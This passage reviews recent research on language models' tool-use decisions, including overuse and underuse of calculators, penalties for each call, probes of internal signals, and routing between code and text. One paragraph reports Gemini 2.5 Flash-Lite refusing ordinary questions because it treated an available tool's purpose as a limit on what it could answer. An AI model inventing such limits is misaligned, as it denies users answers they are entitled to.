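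The other explanation is the reward used in training. If it depends only on correctness, λ is zero and even a tiny gain in accuracy justifies a call. During reinforcement learning with such a reward, Qwen2.5-7B's calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. The reward explains wasted calls but not the lower accuracy on easy questions, since it would still discourage calls that lead to wrong answers. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the extra text from a call disrupts the model's reasoning, but they did not test this separately.

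### Missing calls and lost answers

Whether a question needs a tool depends on the model. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four small models on 4,000 arithmetic problems. They counted a calculator as necessary for a problem if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it.

| Model | Unnecessary call (% of problems) | Necessary call missing (% of problems) | Total mismatch (%) |
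|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2 | 3.5 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0 | 14.5 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4 | 30.1 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0 | 39.0 | 54.0 |

Only Qwen3-8B erred mainly by overusing the calculator. The two Llama models left it unused on most of the problems where they needed it. However, a model that is right nine times out of ten without the calculator still counts as needing it, so some of the missing calls would have made no difference.

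A tool can lower accuracy even when the model does not call it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave six models questions such as the indefinite integral of x², along with a related tool that could not answer them, such as one for definite integrals. Correct answers fell from 98.2% without a tool to 63.5% with one. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool only 7.8% of the time. When asked about a weather instrument that it had named correctly before, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the tool's purpose as a limit on what it was allowed to answer. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast were hardly affected. Adding one sentence to the instructions restored most of the lost correct answers.

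### Prompts against tool use

An obvious way to reduce overuse is to tell the model to use fewer tools. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, using tasks at three levels of difficulty. An easy calculation was 20 + 20, and a hard one was (39,006,255,142 × 342,002,902,703) − 702,386,298. Other tasks required factual knowledge or step-by-step tracing of a program.

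With neutral instructions, six open models made between 2,100 and 4,400 tool calls on 2,250 tasks. The table shows how accuracy (in points) and calls per task changed under other conditions. The last row is for a method that reads a signal from inside the model.

| Method | Easy, accuracy | Easy, calls | Hard, accuracy | Hard, calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Expensive, use sparingly" | −6.3 | −0.55 | −11.1 | −0.35 |
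| No tools allowed | −18.1 | −0.72 | −41.4 | −0.69 |
| Internal signal | −1.1 | −0.66 | −0.8 | −0.24 |

The instruction to use tools sparingly also stopped models from making calls they needed. Accuracy fell almost three times as much per avoided call on hard tasks as on easy ones. Telling models to use tools only if necessary changed almost nothing. Asking them to reason first about whether they needed a tool worked badly for the two Llama models, which often wrote that they would call a tool and then didn't. Accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

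### Reading a signal from inside the model

Sun and colleagues then examined whether a model's internal representation of a task shows that it will need a tool. They read this out with a linear probe, a simple classifier:

1. The model attempts 900 training tasks without tools. Each task it fails gets the label 1 (tool needed), and each task it solves gets 0.
2. Software records the numbers that every layer of the model computes for the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything.
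3. The probe learns a weight for each of these numbers. It adds up the weighted numbers and converts the sum into a probability that the task needs a tool.

On 2,250 new tasks, the probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen task that needs a tool higher than a randomly chosen task that doesn't.

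Software uses the signal to write the first sentence of the model's reply. If the probability is below a threshold, the reply starts with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it starts with a statement that the model needs one. With a threshold of 0.5, this reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. The Llama models' replies only partly followed the opening sentence, so the software also had to write the start of the answer or tool call. The method also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which customers of commercial services usually don't have.

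The probe may partly detect visible features of a task, such as the long numbers and invented names that make a hard task easy to recognise, so its results may not fully support the claim in the paper's title that models "already know" when to call tools. The probe did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones, because it also worked well within each level of difficulty, but it could still have learned which types of task usually need a tool.

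Cheng and colleagues found a similar signal with their own probes, but in the models' later layers it was almost unrelated to the signal that predicted an actual call. They conclude that most mismatches arise between recognising a need and acting on it. Zeng and colleagues argue that models misjudge their own ability, but they base this on how often models call tools. That evidence does not distinguish a wrong judgement from a correct one that has no effect on the model's behaviour.

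Models also have trouble deciding when to stop using a tool. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven models a search source that kept failing. The models judged its results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most rarely stopped searching because of it. A fixed rule that made them answer after five useless results in a row improved every model's success.

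### Common forms of waste

Su and colleagues identified four inefficient patterns and measured each in the model and test where it was most distinct, so the frequencies do not apply to models in general. The last column compares the resources used by solutions with and without each pattern.

| Pattern | Model and test | Share of solutions (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming a finished answer | Qwen3-235B-Instruct, MATH | 81 | 1.77 times |
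| Mixing search and Python | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, WebInstruct | 59 | 2.42 times |
| Using an unfamiliar tool | Qwen2.5-72B, AIME 2024 | 33 | 2.15 times |
| Writing calls in the wrong format | Tongyi-DeepResearch, SimpleQA | 100 | not measured |

Confirming a finished answer is the habit that THINC tries to prevent, but it can still be worthwhile if it catches enough errors.

Mixing tools is less clearly a fault, because WebInstruct includes questions that need both facts and calculations, and the models' instructions were to gather data from the web and then compute with Python. DeepSeek's model combined the two more often than the others did, without a clear gain in accuracy. In one case, it looked up which substances organic farming prohibits, then wrote a Python program just to print the list.

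Qwen2.5-7B was asked to find the largest real part of an expression with complex numbers. It wrote a program that calculated a value but had no `print` command, so Python returned nothing. Su and colleagues suspect that the model had seen little of this kind of tool use in training. Even with a `print` command, the program would have given about 601 instead of 540, because the model had already made a sign error in its text.

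Tongyi-DeepResearch had an accuracy of 4.8% on SimpleQA, while most of the other models scored above 50%. It failed because the researchers had given its search tool a different name and input format from the ones in its training.

### Choosing between text and code

An early method postpones the decision until the model has tried the problem both with and without a tool. In *Automatic Model Selection with Large Language Models for Reasoning*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2023) had a model solve each problem with chain of thought and with PAL. If the answers differed, the model saw both solutions and picked one. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

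| Model | Chain of thought (%) | PAL (%) | Selection (%) | Gain over the better method (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 64.4 | 71.5 | 74.7 | 3.2 |
| ChatGPT | 80.8 | 79.2 | 82.6 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 95.6 | 1.0 |

Choosing between a program and reasoning in text can help only on problems where one method is right and the other wrong. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, both methods solve 70, only the program solves 10 and only the text solves 5. Always using the program gives 80 correct answers. To beat that, a selector has to choose correctly on more than 10 of the 15 problems that only one method solves.

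Selecting between the two methods added fewer percentage points of accuracy as models improved, but it removed about 19% of GPT-4's errors, compared with 11% of Codex's. It also takes more computation than either method alone, since the model writes both solutions and sometimes a third reply to choose between them.

A router chooses a method before the model solves the problem. In *CodeSteer* (2025), a separately trained model directs the one that answers. It might start with text for multiplying small numbers and code for multiplying large ones. After each attempt, it accepts the answer, gives new guidance or switches methods, for example from code to text after several failed programs. A script also checks the code for loops, searches and other real computation, because models often write programs that only restate textual reasoning. *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution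 and Textual Reasoning* (2024) found that code was not always better than text, even on tasks that a program could solve.

### Training with a cost per call

Training can also penalize each call, which makes λ greater than zero. Zeng and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer with the fewest calls and −1 for a wrong answer. Other correct answers lost 0.05 per call, for up to 16 calls. Even a correct answer with 16 calls earned 0.2, much more than a wrong one.

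| Model and reward | GSM8K (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness only | 92.3 | 40.0 | 23.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with cost per call | 92.4 | 35.8 | 24.2 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, correctness only | 94.1 | 56.9 | 54.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with cost per call | 94.9 | 59.2 | 53.3 | 1.1 |

Tool calls fell by 60% or more, while average accuracy hardly changed. The smaller model lost four percentage points on AIME 2024, but that is little more than one problem out of 30.

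*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty for using tools early in training may teach a model to avoid them altogether, before it has learned when they help. With GRPO, even a small penalty can have a large effect, just as Lin and Xu's small bonus for early code did.

Other methods try to penalise only wasteful calls:

- **OTC-PO** uses the fewest calls in any correct reply to the same question as its standard. *CARE-PO* (2026) points out that this standard shifts as the model changes. A single lucky guess without a call could also make useful calls look wasteful.
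- **AdaTIR** takes the difficulty of the problem into account. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports 44.4% fewer calls and a gain of 6.6 points on AIME 2024 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. That gain is about two problems.
- **A judge model** decides whether each call was necessary. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), GPT-5 Nano does this, and the model loses reward for each call that it finds unnecessary. But a call that GPT-5 Nano considers unnecessary may be one that a weaker model needs.

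### Whether stronger models still need help

More capable models have not reliably made better choices about when to use a tool. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on Sun and colleagues' 750 easy tasks, while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B made 864. In Paturi and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about a third of its answers when an unnecessary tool was available, while the smaller GPT-OSS 20B lost almost none. The leading models in Zeng and colleagues' tests called Python less often than the open ones, but still used it on easy questions. The newest of these leading models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are no longer current, and none of these studies tested their successors.

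Models with nearly the same accuracy can also differ greatly in cost. On Su and colleagues' MATH problems, Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 79.2% and GPT-OSS-120B 78.8%. But GPT-OSS-120B made about two and a half times as many calls, and its solutions cost more than six times as much by the study's measure.
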